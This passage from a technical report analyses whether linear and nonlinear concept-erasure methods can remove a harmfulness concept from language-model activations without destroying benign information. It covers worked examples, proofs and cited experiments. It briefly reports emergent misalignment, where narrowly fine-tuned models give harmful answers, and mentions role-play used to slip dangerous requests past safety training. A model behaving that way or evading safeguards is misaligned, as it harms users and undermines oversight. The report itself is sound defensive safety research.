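For an orthogonal projection, this gradient has no component along the deleted directions, so it gives no signal to change how the model uses them at that point. The model has to fit the data some other way.

Casademunt and colleagues applied ablation to *emergent misalignment*, in which fine-tuning a model on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes it give harmful answers to unrelated questions. They found directions associated with the harmful behaviour and ablated them during fine-tuning, without changing the training data. They reported about a tenfold reduction in misaligned answers, with no loss of performance on the fine-tuning task.

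Linear deletion is easier during training than in a finished model because it only has to make a concept harder to use for new learning, rather than remove one the model already relies on. A nonlinear trace of the concept could still support that learning, but the model would have to learn to use that trace instead of the alternatives.

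## How a concept survives linear erasure

LEACE gives harmful and harmless requests the same mean activation but keeps every other difference between them. A small neural network can sometimes recover the concept completely from those differences.

### Equal means, different distributions

In the four-cluster example, the points are (±1, ±1), Z is the sign of x1·x2, and both class means are (0, 0). Cov(X, Z) is therefore zero, the projection Q in the LEACE formula is zero too, and LEACE returns every activation unchanged. Now compute

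|x1 + x2| − |x1 − x2|

This expression equals 2 for both harmful clusters and −2 for both benign ones. A ReLU unit, one of the simplest nonlinear parts of a neural network, outputs its input if the input is positive and zero otherwise. Since |a| = ReLU(a) + ReLU(−a), four of these units can recover Z exactly. The expression always has the same sign as x1·x2, so it gives the right answer for any activation that isn't on an axis, even if the clusters aren't single points.

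A difference in spread can also reveal the concept. Suppose one coordinate follows a normal distribution with mean zero in both classes, but its standard deviation is 2 for harmful requests and 1 for harmless ones. No linear probe can use it. Guessing "harmful" whenever the coordinate is further than 1.36 from zero is right 66% of the time. With ten independent coordinates like this, a probe that sums their squares is right 93% of the time.

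Quirke and Belrose (2025), in *Slowing Learning by Erasing Simple Features*, extend the equal-means theorem to cover such cases. If the classes have the same means and the same covariance matrices, no quadratic predictor does better than a constant guess under a convex loss. The same holds for polynomials of degree N if the classes agree on every moment up to the Nth. (A moment is an average of products of coordinates, so means are first moments and covariances come from second moments.)

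QLEACE is the smallest edit that equalises both the means and the covariances of the classes. In the single-coordinate example, with equal numbers in each class, it would multiply harmful activations by 0.75 and harmless ones by 1.5, giving both classes a standard deviation of 1.5. Because the multiplier depends on the class, QLEACE needs the true label of every activation, as Oracle LEACE does.

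An eraser that uses the label can also add new information about the label to the data. Suppose the original values in both classes ranged from −3 to 3. After QLEACE, harmful values lie between −2.25 and 2.25 and harmless values between −4.5 and 4.5, so a value of 4 must come from the harmless class.

Quirke and Belrose saw something like this when they trained image classifiers on pictures edited with QLEACE. The edits slowed learning in simple feedforward networks. In two more advanced architectures, the loss stayed high for about 16 passes through the data and then dropped sharply, ending lower than for networks trained on the original pictures. They call this "backfiring".

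Quirke and Belrose also tried an approximate version of quadratic erasure that needs no labels. It applies LEACE and then deletes the directions along which the class covariances differ most, which leaves some quadratic information behind. On some datasets, convolutional networks learned faster after this edit than after LEACE alone, apparently because the edit worked as data augmentation. They conclude that known quadratic methods are unreliable. All these experiments used images, so they are only indirect evidence about language models.

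Avitan and Goldberg apply a similar label-free step to activations before a further nonlinear stage. After LEACE, they subtract one class's covariance matrix from the other's and delete the top two eigenvectors of the difference. They consider the remaining directions noise, which may be true of their data but need not be true in general. In the example above, deleting two of the ten coordinates would only lower the quadratic probe's accuracy from 93% to 91%.

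Deleting eigenvectors can also remove too much. In the four-cluster example, the difference between the class covariances is [[0, 2], [2, 0]], whose eigenvectors are the two diagonals, so deleting both leaves nothing. Deleting x2 alone is enough, because x1 is 1 or −1 equally often in both classes, so no predictor of any kind can recover Z from it. An affine edit can therefore sometimes make the representation fully independent of Z while preserving part of it, but neither LEACE nor deleting the covariance eigenvectors produces that edit here.

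A concept can survive even when both classes have the same mean and covariance. Suppose activations lie at the eight corners of a cube centered at the origin, and a corner is harmful if the product of its three coordinates is positive. Both classes have mean zero and identical covariance matrices, but the product still determines the label. With n coordinates, the same construction hides the concept from every polynomial of degree below n. *LEACE* points out that activations could even carry the concept in encrypted form, which no practical probe could decode. That case matters less in a finished model, because its later layers presumably couldn't decode the concept either.

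### What the rest of the network can read

A linear probe is a poor stand-in for the rest of a language model, which has thousands of nonlinear units in each layer. Even the output layer's predictions can reveal a linearly erased concept. This layer computes a score for each token, called a logit, as a weighted sum of the final activation's coordinates, and a softmax then turns the logits into probabilities. Earlier work on erasure assumed that the concept couldn't be recovered from such a layer. In their work on log-linear guardedness, Ravfogel and colleagues agree that it can't be recovered from the logits, but find that it can be recovered from the predictions made from them, because the softmax is nonlinear.

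The construction can be illustrated with the four clusters and four tokens whose weights are α(1, 1), α(−1, 1), α(−1, −1) and α(1, −1). An activation at (1, 1) then has logits of 2α, 0, −2α and 0. The first token gets a probability of 78% with α = 1 and 99.5% with α = 3. Each cluster has its own token, so a second classifier that receives only the chosen token can label the first and third as harmful and the others as benign. Both classifiers are log-linear, and together they recover a concept that neither could recover directly from the activations.

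Ravfogel and colleagues prove that this kind of leakage can't happen with only two possible outputs, provided the activations are guarded against classifiers whose probabilities take just two values. From a yes/no output, an observer learns only which side of a flat boundary the activation lies on, so predicting Z from the output amounts to a linear prediction of Z. However, linear guardedness doesn't guarantee that the condition holds. On the four clusters, a classifier that answers yes when x1 + x2 > 1 does so only for the harmful cluster at (1, 1), so a yes proves that the request is harmful.

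They tested both cases on BERT's activations for biographies after using R-LACE to erase gender. Classifiers trained to choose between two professions leaked very little about gender. They then trained classifiers adversarially to make their output labels carry as much information about gender as possible. With four to eight labels, these classifiers recovered gender almost perfectly.

Those labels no longer stood for professions, so the adversarial result shows the worst-case leakage, not what to expect from an ordinary classifier. But a language model chooses among many thousands of tokens at each step, so the theorem about two-output classifiers offers it little protection.

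Whether a finished model's later layers use a nonlinear trace of a concept depends on what they learned before the edit. If the concept was available in linear form throughout training, they may never have learned to use a nonlinear one. Quirke and Belrose cite evidence that networks learn to use differences in means and covariances before more complicated ones, and LEACE consistently slowed learning in every type of network they tried, but didn't stop it. Linear erasure therefore seems to remove the part of the concept that is easiest to use, but a model fine-tuned after the edit may well learn to use the rest.

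Concept scrubbing gives partial protection. It deletes x1·x2 if a layer writes that product to a new coordinate, but misses it if the layer first multiplies the product by a third coordinate that is randomly 1 or −1, because the result then averages zero in both classes. *LEACE* leaves open whether models trained under such constraints would learn to evade them in this way.

### Circular features

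The arguments so far concern the distribution of activations, whatever the model uses them for. Some concepts may also not have a single direction to delete.

The best-studied examples are days and months. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found circles for both in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B by grouping similar features of sparse autoencoders. To test whether models use these circles, they gave Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B a set of 49 questions, such as which day is two days from Monday. Mistral answered 31 correctly and Llama 29. They then moved the activation for the day to a different point on the circle and set the rest of the activation to its average value. In early layers, this shifted the models' answers almost as much as replacing the whole activation did.

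A linear edit can remove a circle because a circle lies in a plane. If the labels are the seven days of the week, the seven class means span that plane, and LEACE removes the plane's two directions.

The trouble starts with coarser labels. Suppose the target concept is whether a day falls on the weekend, and the seven days are equally common and evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1. LEACE now deletes one direction, the one that points from the centre to the midpoint between Saturday and Sunday. Each day keeps its position along the other direction:

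| Day | Position after LEACE |
|---|---|
| Monday | 0.97 |
| Tuesday | 0.78 |
| Wednesday | 0 |
| Thursday | −0.78 |
| Friday | −0.97 |
| Saturday | −0.43 |
| Sunday | 0.43 |

Weekend days and working days both have an average position of zero, as the theorem requires. But a nonlinear probe can still identify the weekend perfectly by checking whether a day's position is about 0.43 from zero in either direction. Harmfulness could behave the same way, since it is also a yes/no label, applied to many kinds of request. Erasing finer labels would solve the problem, but it would also delete more directions, and with them the distinctions between working days.

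Finer labels work only if they describe everything the plane contains. Engels and colleagues found that phrases such as "very early on Monday" move the activation slightly towards Sunday, which suggested the circle might represent time continuously. A continuous quantity has no finite list of classes, but LEACE can still use numerical labels, such as the cosine and sine of the time. Its guarantee then covers only linear regression with squared error.

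For days of the week, this seems unnecessary. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, argue that the circle is really seven separate states. In Llama-3.1-8B, small changes to an early activation had the least effect on later layers when the activation was near one of the seven days, and more effect when it was between them. Phrases about clock time moved activations around the circle by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days are at least 44 degrees apart. Phrases about the weather moved them about as far.

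They also steered the model while it predicted a train's departure time. Moving the activation halfway to the next day changed the prediction by less than 0.02 hours. A push of the same size along a separate early-to-late direction, outside the plane, changed it by one to two hours. Seven labels therefore seem to describe the plane well, and erasing time of day would require a separate eraser.

It isn't clear how common such features are. Engels and colleagues ranked 1,000 groups of GPT-2 features by how irreducibly multi-dimensional they looked. Days ranked 9th, years 15th and months 28th, but the researchers found few other groups they could interpret and don't know why.

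### Features coded by magnitude

A larger subspace doesn't help when a network stores several things along the same directions at different scales. Suppose a network has to remember two symbols, s1 and s2, each either 1 or −1, and stores them in one coordinate as

h = s1 + 0.1·s2

The four combinations of s1 and s2 give h values of 1.1, 0.9, −0.9 and −1.1, so anyone who knows the code can read both symbols from h. But the best linear regression on h explains only about 1% of the variance in s2, so s2 looks almost absent. An affine eraser can hide s2 only by deleting h, which also removes s1. Rounding h to 1 or −1 would remove s2 and keep s1, but rounding isn't an affine edit.

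*Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (Csordás, Manning and colleagues, 2024) reports codes of this kind in trained gated recurrent units, networks that read a sequence one symbol at a time and keep a single activation as memory. The networks read up to nine random symbols and then had to repeat them. In the smallest networks, the gates that admit new input closed gradually, so each symbol entered the memory at a smaller scale than the one before. The paper calls the result an "onion" because every direction cuts through several layers.

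To see how a network stored the symbols, they tried to swap some in its memory and checked whether it then repeated the altered sequence correctly. One intervention assumed that each position had its own linear subspace, another that each pair of neighbouring symbols had one, and the last that each position had its own scale.

| Size of memory | Subspace per position | Subspace per pair | Scale per position |
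|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 0% | 1% | 83% |
| 64 | 0% | 1% | 87% |
| 128 | 1% | 54% | 89% |
| 256 | 18% | 97% | 91% |
| 512 | 91% | 100% | 95% |
| 1,024 | 100% | 100% | 94% |

At sizes 48 and 64, neither linear intervention worked. A subspace large enough to contain every version of the second symbol also contains the other symbols, because the network uses the same directions for all of them. At size 512 and above, each position had its own subspace, so an affine eraser could in principle delete one symbol and leave the others.

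Csordás and colleagues suggest that networks tend to use separate subspaces when they have enough capacity for the task. Language models have thousands of dimensions, but they also have far more to store than nine symbols. The results show that ordinary training can produce magnitude codes, but they come from small recurrent networks on an artificial task, so they provide little evidence about whether a language model would store harmfulness in a magnitude code.

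### New kinds of prompt

Even if a model stores harmfulness along a single direction, an eraser is guaranteed to make the class means equal only for the kind of data used to fit it. Let v be the difference between the harmful and harmless means in that data, d the same difference for a new kind of prompt, and P the eraser's projection matrix. The edit changes d to P·d. For a yes/no concept, LEACE deletes only the direction of v, so P·d is zero only if d is a multiple of v.

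On the toy data with two coordinates, v is (1, 0) and LEACE maps (x1, x2) to (0.8·x2, x2). Suppose a new set of prompts has means of (0.5, 0.3) for harmful requests and (−0.5, −0.3) for harmless ones. The means differ by (1, 0.6) before the edit and (0.48, 0.6) after it. About two thirds of the gap remains, and a new linear probe can use it to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones.

Some changes in the prompts don't stop an eraser from working. If a new context moves harmful and harmless activations by the same amount, d stays equal to v. Gupta and colleagues found a similar pattern for days of the week. They took short excerpts of web text that ended in a day and made six more versions of each by changing only the day. Across excerpts, activations for the same day were scattered, typically 0.65 times the circle's radius from their centre. Subtracting each excerpt's average over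 its seven versions cut this to 0.23. Most of the scatter therefore came from shifts that all seven days shared, which would not stop an eraser for days from working.

Harmful and harmless requests often come in different contexts. If people use role-play to get dangerous requests past safety training but ask harmless questions plainly, d includes the shift that role-play causes. LEACE won't delete that shift if the fitting data contained no role-play.

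A change in the mix of requests can be enough on its own. In the chemistry example, LEACE made harmful and harmless requests both average zero on the chemistry coordinate. It left that coordinate at 0.2 for harmful requests about chemistry and −1.8 for harmful requests on other topics, and at 1.8 and −0.2 for the matching harmless ones. If the four kinds become equally common, the harmful average falls to −0.8 and the harmless average rises to 0.8. Ranking requests by this coordinate would then put a random harmless request above a random harmful one 75% of the time. Before the edit, the chemistry coordinate would have had no relation to harm in this new mix, so LEACE created that relation itself. (The unedited harm coordinate separated the classes perfectly, so the edit still reduces the total leakage.)

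Fitting the eraser on a wider range of prompts helps, but making the harmful and harmless means equal within every kind of prompt can require deleting one direction per kind, and each deletion may damage something benign. Wider fitting also doesn't help with kinds of prompt that nobody thought to include. Shah and colleagues' harm detector lost much of its accuracy on new datasets, so directions for harmfulness seem to vary with the data.

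### Why approximate linearity is still plausible

Even so, there are theoretical reasons to expect language models to usually store concepts in approximately linear form, at least near the output. *Concept Component Analysis* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) derives approximate linearity from the way language models predict the next token.

Let f(x) be the activation that the output layer receives for a context x, and let g(y) be the output layer's weights for token y. The model's probabilities come from a softmax over f(x)·g(y), so for any two tokens

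f(x)·(g(y) − g(y0)) = log p(y | x) − log p(y0 | x)

If f(x) has m dimensions and there are m + 1 tokens whose weights differ in m independent directions, we can solve these equations exactly for f(x), so the activation is a linear function of the log-odds between next tokens.

To get from tokens to concepts, Liu and colleagues assume that discrete concepts z1, z2 and so on generate both the context and the next token. They then show that

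f(x) ≈ A·[log p(z1 | x); log p(z2 | x); …] + b

Here A is a fixed matrix with one column for each value of each concept. A yes/no concept has two columns, which multiply log p and log(1 − p), where p is the probability of the concept given the context. If the columns of A are independent, a linear probe can read the log-odds of any concept from the activation.

Besides a model that predicts the next token optimally, the result requires three conditions:

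- The tokens' weights are varied enough to solve for f(x), as above.
- The context almost completely determines the concepts.
- Knowing the next token changes the probabilities of the concepts only slightly, whichever token it is.

The theorem assumes that the context determines the concepts, which is doubtful for harmfulness. A question about how a toxin works may come from a student or a poisoner, and the text often doesn't show which. Separating harmful from benign requests matters most in these ambiguous cases. The theorem also covers only the activation that feeds the output layer, while most erasers edit earlier activations.

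Liu and colleagues tested a method based on the theorem on models from the Pythia, Gemma and Qwen families. The method looks for the concepts without using labels, and the main experiments didn't erase any of them. For 27 pairs of texts that differ in a single concept, its features correlated at about 0.7 to 0.8 with the outputs of trained linear probes, compared with 0.6 to 0.7 for sparse autoencoders. Because the comparison was with linear probes, this is evidence that the method finds linearly readable concepts, but not that models store everything about a concept linearly.

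The theorem gives only limited support to erasure. Suppose half the harmful requests are obvious and half are borderline, and consider only the two log-probabilities for harmfulness:

| Request | p | log p | log(1 − p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, obvious | 0.999 | −0.001 | −6.91 |
| Harmful, borderline | 0.6 | −0.51 | −0.92 |
| Harmless | 0.05 | −3.00 | −0.05 |

These three points don't lie on a line. LEACE deletes the direction between the class means, which puts the harmless point halfway between the two harmful ones. The class means are now equal, but a nonlinear probe can still separate the middle point from the outer two. Linearity in the log-probabilities therefore doesn't ensure that deleting one direction removes the concept.

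Deleting both of the concept's columns is still an affine edit, and it would remove the concept's own contribution to the activation. But other concepts that correlate with harmfulness could still reveal it, and the edit can leave those concepts intact only if their columns are independent of the two deleted ones. A model with more concepts than dimensions can't keep all its columns independent, so deleting some may remove part of what the model uses for others.

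## Whether nonlinear erasure must destroy benign information

Linear guardedness leaves a concept readable to nonlinear probes, so stopping every probe requires making the edited activations fully independent of the concept. This can make some loss of benign information unavoidable, but the amount depends on how strongly the harmful and benign labels are associated, and it can be zero. Yang and colleagues claim that all benign information must be lost, which would make it pointless to look for better nonlinear erasers, but the theorem behind their claim is false.

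### The theorem and where its proof fails

The theorem comes from the May 2025 version of the paper, and Yang and colleagues give it in the same form on their project page. Let μ be the mean activation, and suppose that X and Z are statistically dependent. According to the theorem, every nonconstant edit r that makes r(X) independent of Z satisfies

E‖r(X) − X‖² > E‖X − μ‖²

The left side is the edit's distortion, and the right side is the distortion from replacing every activation with the mean. Yang and colleagues conclude that no nonconstant edit can perfectly erase a harmful concept while preserving benign information.

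This statement applies to both affine and nonlinear edits, whether or not the concept lies along a single direction, so a linear example is enough to test it.

Suppose activations have two coordinates, X = (Z, U). Z is 1 or −1 with equal probability, and U is a benign quantity, independent of Z, with mean 0 and variance 4. Setting the first coordinate to 0 leaves only U, so the edited activation is independent of Z. The distortion is E[Z²] = 1. Replacing every activation with the mean, (0, 0), has a distortion of 1 + 4 = 5. According to the theorem, the first edit should have the larger distortion, but its distortion is a fifth of the second's, and it leaves U unchanged.

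LEACE would make exactly this edit. The theorem therefore also contradicts the paper's own claim that linear erasure can spare benign abilities.

The proof starts by expanding the distortion:

E‖r(X) − X‖² = E‖r(X)‖² − 2·E[r(X)·X] + E‖X‖²

It then replaces X in the middle term with its conditional mean given Z, E[X | Z]. Because r(X) is independent of Z, the middle term becomes −2·E[r(X)]·μ, and the whole expression simplifies to

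E‖X − μ‖² + E‖r(X) − μ‖²

This is larger than the constant edit's distortion unless r(X) always equals μ, which would prove the theorem. But the replacement isn't valid. Activations vary within each class, and r(X) varies with them, so averaging X over the class before multiplying changes the result. The correct expression has a third term:

E‖X − μ‖² + E‖r(X) − μ‖² − 2·E[(r(X) − μ)·(X − μ)]

In the example, this is 5 + 4 − 8 = 1. The missing term measures how closely the edited activation follows the original, so the proof leaves out what an eraser is supposed to preserve.

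The replacement would be valid if all harmful requests had one activation and all harmless requests had another. The constant edit would then be the only one that hides the concept, but only because the activations would contain no other information.

Yang and colleagues still make the infeasibility claim in the abstract of the July 2026 revision, *Concept Concentration for Faithful Representation Intervention*. But in the lay summary for the ICML version, they claim only that entanglement between harmful and benign concepts makes erasure difficult, which is much easier to defend.

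### Where an affine eraser can keep nothing

A nonlinear eraser can also do better than a constant output in cases where an affine eraser can't. Suppose the activation is a single number X, spread evenly between −1 and 1, and a request is harmful when X is positive. An affine eraser has to multiply X by zero, because any other multiple leaves harmful and benign requests with different means. Its best constant output is 0, which gives a distortion of 1/3.

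Subtracting 1/2 from every positive activation and adding 1/2 to every negative one spreads both classes evenly between −1/2 and 1/2, so no probe of any kind can tell them apart. Every activation moves by exactly 1/2, so the distortion is 1/4.

However, low distortion doesn't guarantee that a particular benign label survives. Let Y indicate whether X is more than 1/2 away from zero. The shift destroys Y completely, even though Y is independent of harmfulness and erasing harmfulness shouldn't have to affect it. For example, an edited value of 0.2 is equally likely to have come from 0.7, which is more than 1/2 away from zero, or from −0.3, which isn't. The same ambiguity occurs at every other edited value.

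A different edit, r(x) = |x| − 1/2, maps x and −x to the same point. It hides the sign as well as the constant does and preserves Y perfectly, but it moves the activations further.

| Edit | Distortion | Best accuracy on harmfulness | Best accuracy on Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 100% | 100% |
| Constant | 1/3 | 50% | 50% |
| Shift each half | 1/4 | 50% | 50% |
| Fold | 5/12 | 50% | 100% |

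So a theorem about distortion couldn't have shown that benign information must be lost, even if its proof had been correct. There are in fact data on which the distortion claim is true. Keep the same X, but suppose that harmfulness is a matter of degree, so that a request with activation x is harmful (Z = 1) with probability (1 + x)/2 and otherwise harmless (Z = −1). The average of Z at x is then x itself. For any edit that makes r(X) independent of Z,

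E[r(X)·X] = E[r(X)·Z] = E[r(X)]·E[Z] = 0

The term that the proof dropped is zero here, and the constant has the lowest distortion. But the fold, |X|, still determines Y and contains no information about Z, because at any given distance from zero, positive and negative values are equally common and their chances of being harmful average to 1/2.

Extreme nonlinearity doesn't have to make erasure destroy much benign information either. In the cube example from the last section, extended to n independent coordinates, a request is harmful if the product of all the coordinates is positive. Deleting any one coordinate leaves the other n − 1 independent of harmfulness, because whatever their values, the deleted coordinate was equally likely to make the product positive or negative. This edit is affine and keeps n − 1 of the activation's n bits.

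### The loss that no edit can avoid

Some loss is unavoidable when the benign label is evidence about the harmful one. Entropy, H(Y), measures the uncertainty in Y in bits, and a label equally likely to be yes or no has 1 bit. H(Y | Z) is the uncertainty about Y that remains after learning Z, and the mutual information I(Y; Z) is H(Y) − H(Y | Z).

If r(X) is independent of Z, then

I(r(X); Y) ≤ I(r(X); Y, Z) = I(r(X); Z) + I(r(X); Y | Z) ≤ H(Y | Z)

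The first step holds because learning about Y and Z together gives at least as much information as learning about Y alone. The second step is the chain rule for mutual information. Its first term is zero by assumption, and its second term can't exceed the uncertainty in Y that remains once Z is known.

An activation that fully encodes a benign concept Y carries H(Y) bits about it. After a harmful concept Z is completely erased, at most H(Y | Z) of those bits can remain, so the erasure removes at least H(Y) − H(Y | Z) bits, which is the mutual information I(Y; Z). If Y and Z are fair binary labels that agree 90% of the time, H(Y) is 1 bit and H(Y | Z) is about 0.47 bits, so the erasure removes at least about 0.53 bits of information about Y.

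The true cost in this case is higher still. Suppose 90% of harmful requests have Y = 1, compared with 10% of harmless ones. An edited activation that proves Y = 1 has to be equally common in both classes, so it can cover at most 10% of requests. The same limit applies to an edited activation that proves Y = 0. For the remaining 80%, harmful requests with Y = 1 have to look the same as harmless requests with Y = 0, and the edited activation gives no information about Y. At most 0.2 bits survive. (Activations that give only partial evidence about Y can't beat this, because entropy is concave.)

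If Y and the erased label are both binary and balanced, and they agree with frequency a ≥ 1/2, erasure removes at least 2a − 1 bits of information about Y and limits accuracy on Y to 1.5 − a. An edit can reach both limits if the activations encode both labels and the edit can use some randomness.

| Agreement between Y and Z | Loss guaranteed by I(Y; Z) | Smallest possible loss | Best accuracy on Y after erasure |
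|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 bits | 0 bits | 100% |
| 60% | 0.03 bits | 0.20 bits | 90% |
| 75% | 0.19 bits | 0.50 bits | 75% |
| 90% | 0.53 bits | 0.80 bits | 60% |
| 99% | 0.92 bits | 0.98 bits | 51% |

Linear guardedness doesn't require this loss of benign information, because two labels can agree 90% of the time and still have different directions. When labels overlap this much, meeting the stricter nonlinear standard destroys much more benign information, whether or not the model encodes the concept linearly.

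When the labels Y and Z are independent, I(Y; Z) is zero, and erasing Z need not destroy any information about Y. The simplest proof is an edit that outputs only Y, since Y reveals nothing about Z.

But this applies to one benign label at a time. In the example with n coordinates, each coordinate is independent of harmfulness, and an eraser could preserve any n − 1 of them. It can't preserve all n, because together they determine whether the request is harmful. Someone with a long list of benign abilities would have to check them jointly against the concept, since checking each one separately can miss a conflict.

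The amount of benign information lost also depends on how common harmful requests are. If only 1% of requests are harmful and the proportions within each class stay the same, an edit can leave every harmless activation unchanged and change the harmful ones to match. Y then remains readable for all harmless requests and 20% of harmful ones, or 99.2% of all requests. The loss is confined to harmful requests, where most people would want it.

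### Limits from information theory and fair prediction

Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure*, work out how much of the whole activation can survive full independence, not just how much of one benign label. In this report's notation, they prove that

I(r(X); X) ≤ H(X | Z)

so at best, an eraser removes the information about the concept and keeps everything else. They assume that there are finitely many possible activations and that no activation occurs in more than one class.

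A simple example has four activations, two for each class. Mapping each class's pair onto the same two outputs hides the class. If all four activations are equally likely, the original activation contains 2 bits and the edited one contains 1, and the missing bit is the one that identifies the class. The same approach loses only the concept's information whenever the classes have the same list of activation probabilities, in any order.

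When the probabilities differ, an eraser may need randomness. Suppose the harmful class has two activations that each occur half the time, and the harmless class has two that occur 30% and 70% of the time. No deterministic edit except a constant can make the classes look alike, because 30% and 70% can't be grouped to give 50% and 50%. A random edit can send one harmful activation to output A and the other to B. It can then send the 30% harmless activation to A, and the 70% one to A two times in seven and to B otherwise, so that both outputs occur half the time in each class. This loses some information within the harmless class, so the edit keeps less than H(X | Z), but still much more than a constant would.

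Chowdhury and colleagues also bound the leakage from erasers that leave some of the concept behind. An eraser that keeps u bits of information about X must leak at least u − H(X | Z) bits about the concept. The bound requires no leakage when u is at most H(X | Z), and above that the minimum leakage rises by one bit for each extra bit kept.

In tests on synthetic data with three coordinates, their erasers hid the concept and reached the limit when the classes had matching probabilities. INLP and LEACE kept much of the information but did not fully hide the concept, while two earlier nonlinear methods hid it but lost a lot of useful information. These results show that perfect erasure is possible when the distributions are known exactly, but nobody has that knowledge for a language model.

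Research on fair prediction answers the related question of how far the values have to move. In *Fair Regression with Wasserstein Barycenters*, Chzhen, Denis and colleagues (2020) look for the most accurate numerical prediction whose distribution is independent of a sensitive attribute such as gender. The best predictions follow the *Wasserstein barycentre* of the groups' original distributions, which is the distribution the groups can reach with the least average squared movement.

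For a single number there is a quantile formula, which *Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport* (2026) also uses:

1. Find the value's rank within its own class, such as the 70th percentile.
2. Find the value at that rank in every class.
3. Replace the original with the average of these values, weighted by the size of each class.

In the example with X between −1 and 1, 0.7 is at the 70th percentile of the harmful class. The harmless value at that rank is −0.3, and the average of the two is 0.2, which is where the shift sent 0.7. The shift is therefore the barycentre edit, and no other edit that hides the concept has a distortion below 1/4.

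Chzhen and colleagues assume that the sensitive attribute is available when making a prediction. In the example, the activation's sign reveals the class, so the eraser needs no label. But the formula needs labels in the earlier example of two normal distributions with mean zero and standard deviations of 2 and 1, because a value such as 1.2 could belong to either class. With labels, it gives the same edit as QLEACE, and the distortion is 0.25.

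Even without labels, an eraser can keep the sign of each value here, because positive and negative values are equally common in both classes and the sign therefore carries no information about harm. Replacing every positive value with 1.2 and every negative value with −1.2 gives a distortion of 1.07, compared with 2.5 for replacing every value with a constant. The distortion would be lower still if the eraser knew the labels.

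### The entanglement bound for image models

The limits so far apply when erasure aims for independence. *You Can't Have It Both Ways* (Wang, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues, 2026) studies a different aim in diffusion models, which generate pictures from text. The model should stop drawing one thing, such as horses, but still draw related things, such as donkeys.

Their bound uses four quantities:

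- ε is the highest probability that the edited model draws a horse, over all prompts.
- γ is the average distance that the edit moves the activations for other concepts.
- κ is the share of the horse region in activation space that other concepts also occupy.
- L is the most that the probability of drawing a horse can change when the activation moves by one unit.

They prove that γ ≥ κ(1 − ε)/L. After erasure, a prompt that used to produce a horse must do so with probability at most ε, so its activation has to move by at least (1 − ε)/L. If some donkey activations lie in the same region as the horse activations, they have to move as well.

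The last step is the weakest. κ is a share of the horse region, while γ is an average over prompts for every other concept. If donkeys were one concept in a thousand, moving all their activations would barely change that average. The proof needs a further regularity assumption to connect the two. Activations can also move without losing information, as the fold showed. The formula is probably more useful for ranking concepts by how hard they are to erase than for predicting how much damage erasure does.

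The experiments give some support for such a ranking. Wang and colleagues tested thirteen methods on Stable Diffusion v1.4, with dogs, cats, horses, bears and castles as targets. They measured erasure by how rarely prompts naming the target still produced it, and preservation by how often the model still drew related concepts, on a scale where the original model scores 100.

| Method | Erasure | Preservation of related concepts |
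|---|---|---|
| STEREO | 99.8 | 18.0 |
| TRUST | 94.2 | 76.4 |
| UCE | 80.6 | 88.6 |

Across the five targets, no method averaged both above 90 on erasure and above 80 on preservation. STEREO's preservation score fell steadily as the estimated κ rose, from 32.0 for castles (κ = 0.27) to 1.8 for dogs (κ = 0.89).

Castles also differ from the four animals in ways other than overlap, so the researchers added snakes, fish, trees, butterflies and cars. With four of the methods, average preservation fell as predicted when κ rose from 0.37 to 0.83, but only from 65.0 to 58.8.

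The failure of thirteen methods also doesn't prove that every method must fail, and the choice of method made a large difference. TRUST erased nearly as much as STEREO but preserved more than four times as much. Wang and colleagues tested only object categories, and they list harmful content among the concepts they haven't tested.

Their theorem requires no damage when κ is zero, just as the information bound requires no loss when the benign and harmful labels are independent. In both cases, any required loss comes from overlap between benign and harmful information. Neither result is evidence that a nonlinear concept is impossible to erase.

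### Finding an eraser that exists

An eraser that removes a concept and preserves other information can exist even if no one is able to find it. In *LEACE*, Belrose and colleagues conjecture that no practical method can hide a concept from every nonlinear probe without destroying other information, unless it uses detailed knowledge of how the data were generated. They suspect that erasing a concept is at least as hard as extracting it. For example, if a model stored the concept in encrypted form, an eraser might have to break the encryption to remove the concept without damaging anything else.

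This is a conjecture about computation, and all the counterexamples above are consistent with it because in each one we knew exactly how the concept determined the activations. Belrose and colleagues make the same exception. They write that it may be possible to cut the links through which the concept influences the activations if the process that generated the data is known.

The word "nondestructively" matters in their conjecture because an eraser can often avoid the hard part of extraction by destroying other information. In the example with n coordinates, deleting any one of them erases the concept, even though extracting it requires multiplying them all. But whoever chooses the edit still has to know which product defines the concept. If it were the product of only the first three coordinates, deleting the tenth would leave the concept fully readable.

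Even with complete knowledge, the best edit can be hard to compute. When the classes have different probabilities, Chowdhury and colleagues look for the pairing between each class and a common set of outputs that loses the least information. Finding it exactly is NP-hard, so no known algorithm is fast for every large instance. A simple greedy method comes within 0.53 bits of the optimum for each pair of distributions, so this obstacle is fairly mild. They also have to choose the common output distribution. They try each class's own distribution and a numerical search, but finding the best one remains an open problem.

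Continuous activations avoid part of the difficulty, because an eraser doesn't need randomness to make two known classes match. *Parametric Fairness with Statistical Guarantees* (2023) cites the standard result that when a distribution has a density, the optimal way to transport it onto another is deterministic.

Estimating the distributions is a much bigger problem. LEACE needs only means and covariances, but full independence depends on the whole distribution. Splitting each of 20 coordinates into a high half and a low half gives more than a million combinations, and a language model's activations have thousands of coordinates.

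Chowdhury and colleagues had to estimate the distributions from samples when they erased gender from GloVe word vectors and religion from 3,072-dimensional embeddings of online comments. They attribute a slight loss of useful information on GloVe to this estimation. Their erasers leaked less than the alternatives, but the researchers measured leakage with a trained classifier, which gives only a lower bound on the remaining information. The guarantee of perfect erasure on synthetic data therefore doesn't carry over to these embeddings.

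Small errors in a nonlinear eraser can also expose the concept in ways that a linear eraser's errors don't. In the earlier example, where X lies between −1 and 1, the fitted eraser might put the boundary between the classes at 0.1 instead of 0. It would then treat harmful activations between 0 and 0.1 as harmless and move them up to between 0.5 and 0.6, where no harmless activation lands. A new probe can identify these activations, which make up 10% of the harmful class, as harmful with certainty. The error also leaves 10% of the harmless class in a range that no harmful activation reaches.

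Estimating that boundary means training a harmfulness classifier. The edit that leaves harmless activations untouched needs an even more accurate classifier, because it must identify every harmful request before disguising it. Anyone with a classifier that accurate could use it to refuse the requests directly.

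## Methods that guard against nonlinear predictors

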